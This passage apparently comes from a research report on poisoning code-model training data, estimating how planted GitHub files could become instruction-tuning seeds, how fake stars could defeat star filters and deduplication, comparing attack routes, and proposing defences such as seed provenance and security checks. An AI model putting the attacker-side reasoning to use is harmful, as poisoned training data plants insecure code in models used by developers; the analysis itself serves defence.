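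Deletion rates among the flagged repositories and accounts were as high as 90%. A planted repository has no effect on a corpus if GitHub removes it before the corpus builder copies it. But Lozhkov and colleagues took their code from Software Heritage, a public archive that copies repositories periodically, so a repository deleted after the archive copied it could still enter their corpus.

An attacker has to pay for popularity only where developers use it to select code. Huang and colleagues tested a filter that kept only files from repositories with at least five stars. They found that a small model trained on the filtered code performed worse than one trained on all the code, and they think this is because the filter made the data less diverse. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so a single batch would get a repository past this filter. Filtering by stars can therefore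 lower a model's quality while providing little security.

Stars can matter even without a star filter. When Huang et al. and Lozhkov et al. found duplicate files, they favoured the copy with more stars. This usually protects a popular file from being replaced by a poisoned copy, but an attacker could use fake stars to get the poisoned copy chosen instead.

The attacker also has to wait. Code collection for The Stack ended in June 2022, and Magicoder appeared 18 months later. The attacker can't change the payload once it is in a corpus, while the tools for finding it keep improving. A disguise that works when the attacker publishes the file may fail by the time a developer uses it.

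### Easier ways to reach a model or its users

Planted files can affect a model through pretraining without becoming seeds. If 6,400 planted Python files had entered StarCoder's training data, pretraining on that data could have included all of them in full. About 20 would have become Magicoder seeds, and only one or two of those seeds would have contained a complete three-line passage. Pretraining can also repeat the files. Lozhkov and colleagues trained their StarCoder2 models for 4.5 to 5.3 passes over the data.

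A poisoned instruction pair may have more influence than a pretraining file because it comes later in training and resembles a user's request. But for each planted file that became a seed, about 321 others would be available only for pretraining, so a pair would need hundreds of times the influence of a whole file for the seed route to have the greater effect. No study has compared the two routes directly, but poisoned seeds seem to be more a by-product of ordinary corpus poisoning than a reason to attempt it.

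Other attacks reach their targets more directly:

| Route | What has to go right for the attacker | What reaches the model or user | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed snippets | A developer draws the passage and the teacher keeps the payload | A new task and solution | Until someone builds a corpus, generates tasks and trains a student |
| Pretraining on planted files | The files enter the corpus | The whole file, often several times | Until someone builds a corpus and trains a model |
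| A poisoned dataset or model | Other people adopt it | Exactly what the attacker prepared | Until adoption |
| Code that an assistant searches while answering | The file enters the collection and matches a request | The planted code, as an example in the prompt | Short |
| A repository containing malware | Somebody downloads and runs it | The malware itself | Short |

The image-dataset attack, estimated at $60, also compares well with planting seed snippets, because the attacker knew in advance that the dataset included the images. The main advantages of planting seeds are that it exposes the attacker less than publishing a poisoned dataset or model, and that one campaign could affect several developers. An attacker who wants a quick or reliable result would probably choose another method.

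### Defences that the evidence supports

Developers need relatively few seeds, so they can choose them carefully. They could take seeds from projects with several established contributors and a long history of changes, which would follow Jahanshahi and Mockus's advice to prioritize code that programmers have modified repeatedly. The selection should also include a fair number of less popular projects, given what Huang and colleagues found about diversity.

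The developer could also take seeds only from code that predates OSS-Instruct's release in December 2023. An attacker could not have aimed at OSS-Instruct before then, though a file planted to poison pretraining could still become a seed. The developer should rely on the date when an archive copied the file, because programmers can set the dates in a repository's history themselves. However, old code contains outdated library calls and flaws that later versions fixed. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing such files with their corrected versions, but this could bring in changes made after the cut-off date, which the developer would have to check separately.

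A limit on seeds per owner would make a campaign more expensive. Lozhkov and colleagues applied a similar limit to pull requests from each repository to increase diversity. They kept a pull request with a probability of 80% if it was the repository's only one and 10% if the repository had 1,000, and they kept about 100 from each larger repository.

Limiting each owner to one seed helps less if attackers can easily create accounts. With 6,400 planted files, an attacker could expect about 20 Magicoder seeds without the limit. The limit would reduce this to 8.6 if the files were spread evenly over 10 accounts, but only to 18 with 100 accounts. Developers also have to identify the owner correctly. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the cleaned subset of The Stack v2 listed the wrong original project for 62% of files that programmers had copied between projects.

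Security checks on the generated solutions are probably the most useful defence, because they catch flaws from planted seeds, careless programmers and the teacher model. Static analysis flagged about 6% of the GitHub functions that Xia and Alalfi examined. If it flagged the same share of Magicoder's solutions, the filter would remove about 4,500 samples. Wei and colleagues removed more than that with almost no loss of performance.

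A language model could then review the remaining solutions for flaws that static analysis misses. CodeTracer costs less than a tenth of a cent per file, so reviewing 75,000 solutions at that rate would cost about $50. The real cost would probably be higher, because CodeTracer only has to look for a flaw that has already been identified. The model should also read the task, in case the task itself requires an insecure choice.

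Finally, developers should record which seed produced each task. Ideally, the record would include the file's cryptographic hash, its repository and owner, the lines used, the date it was copied, and the teacher model and prompt. If a user reports insecure code, a tool like CodeTracer could find the responsible training pairs, and the record would show where each pair's seed came from. The developer could then check other seeds from the same owner and warn anyone who had reused the dataset.

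The hash would also help find related files in the wider corpus. Pennino and colleagues built an index of the structure of 52.1 million source files, each identified by a hash of its contents. With simplified versions of existing security rules, searches of the index missed no matching files. The searches they timed across the full collection took from under a second to just over two minutes. An investigator who found one planted passage could use such an index to look for the same structure elsewhere, even if the attacker had changed the names.
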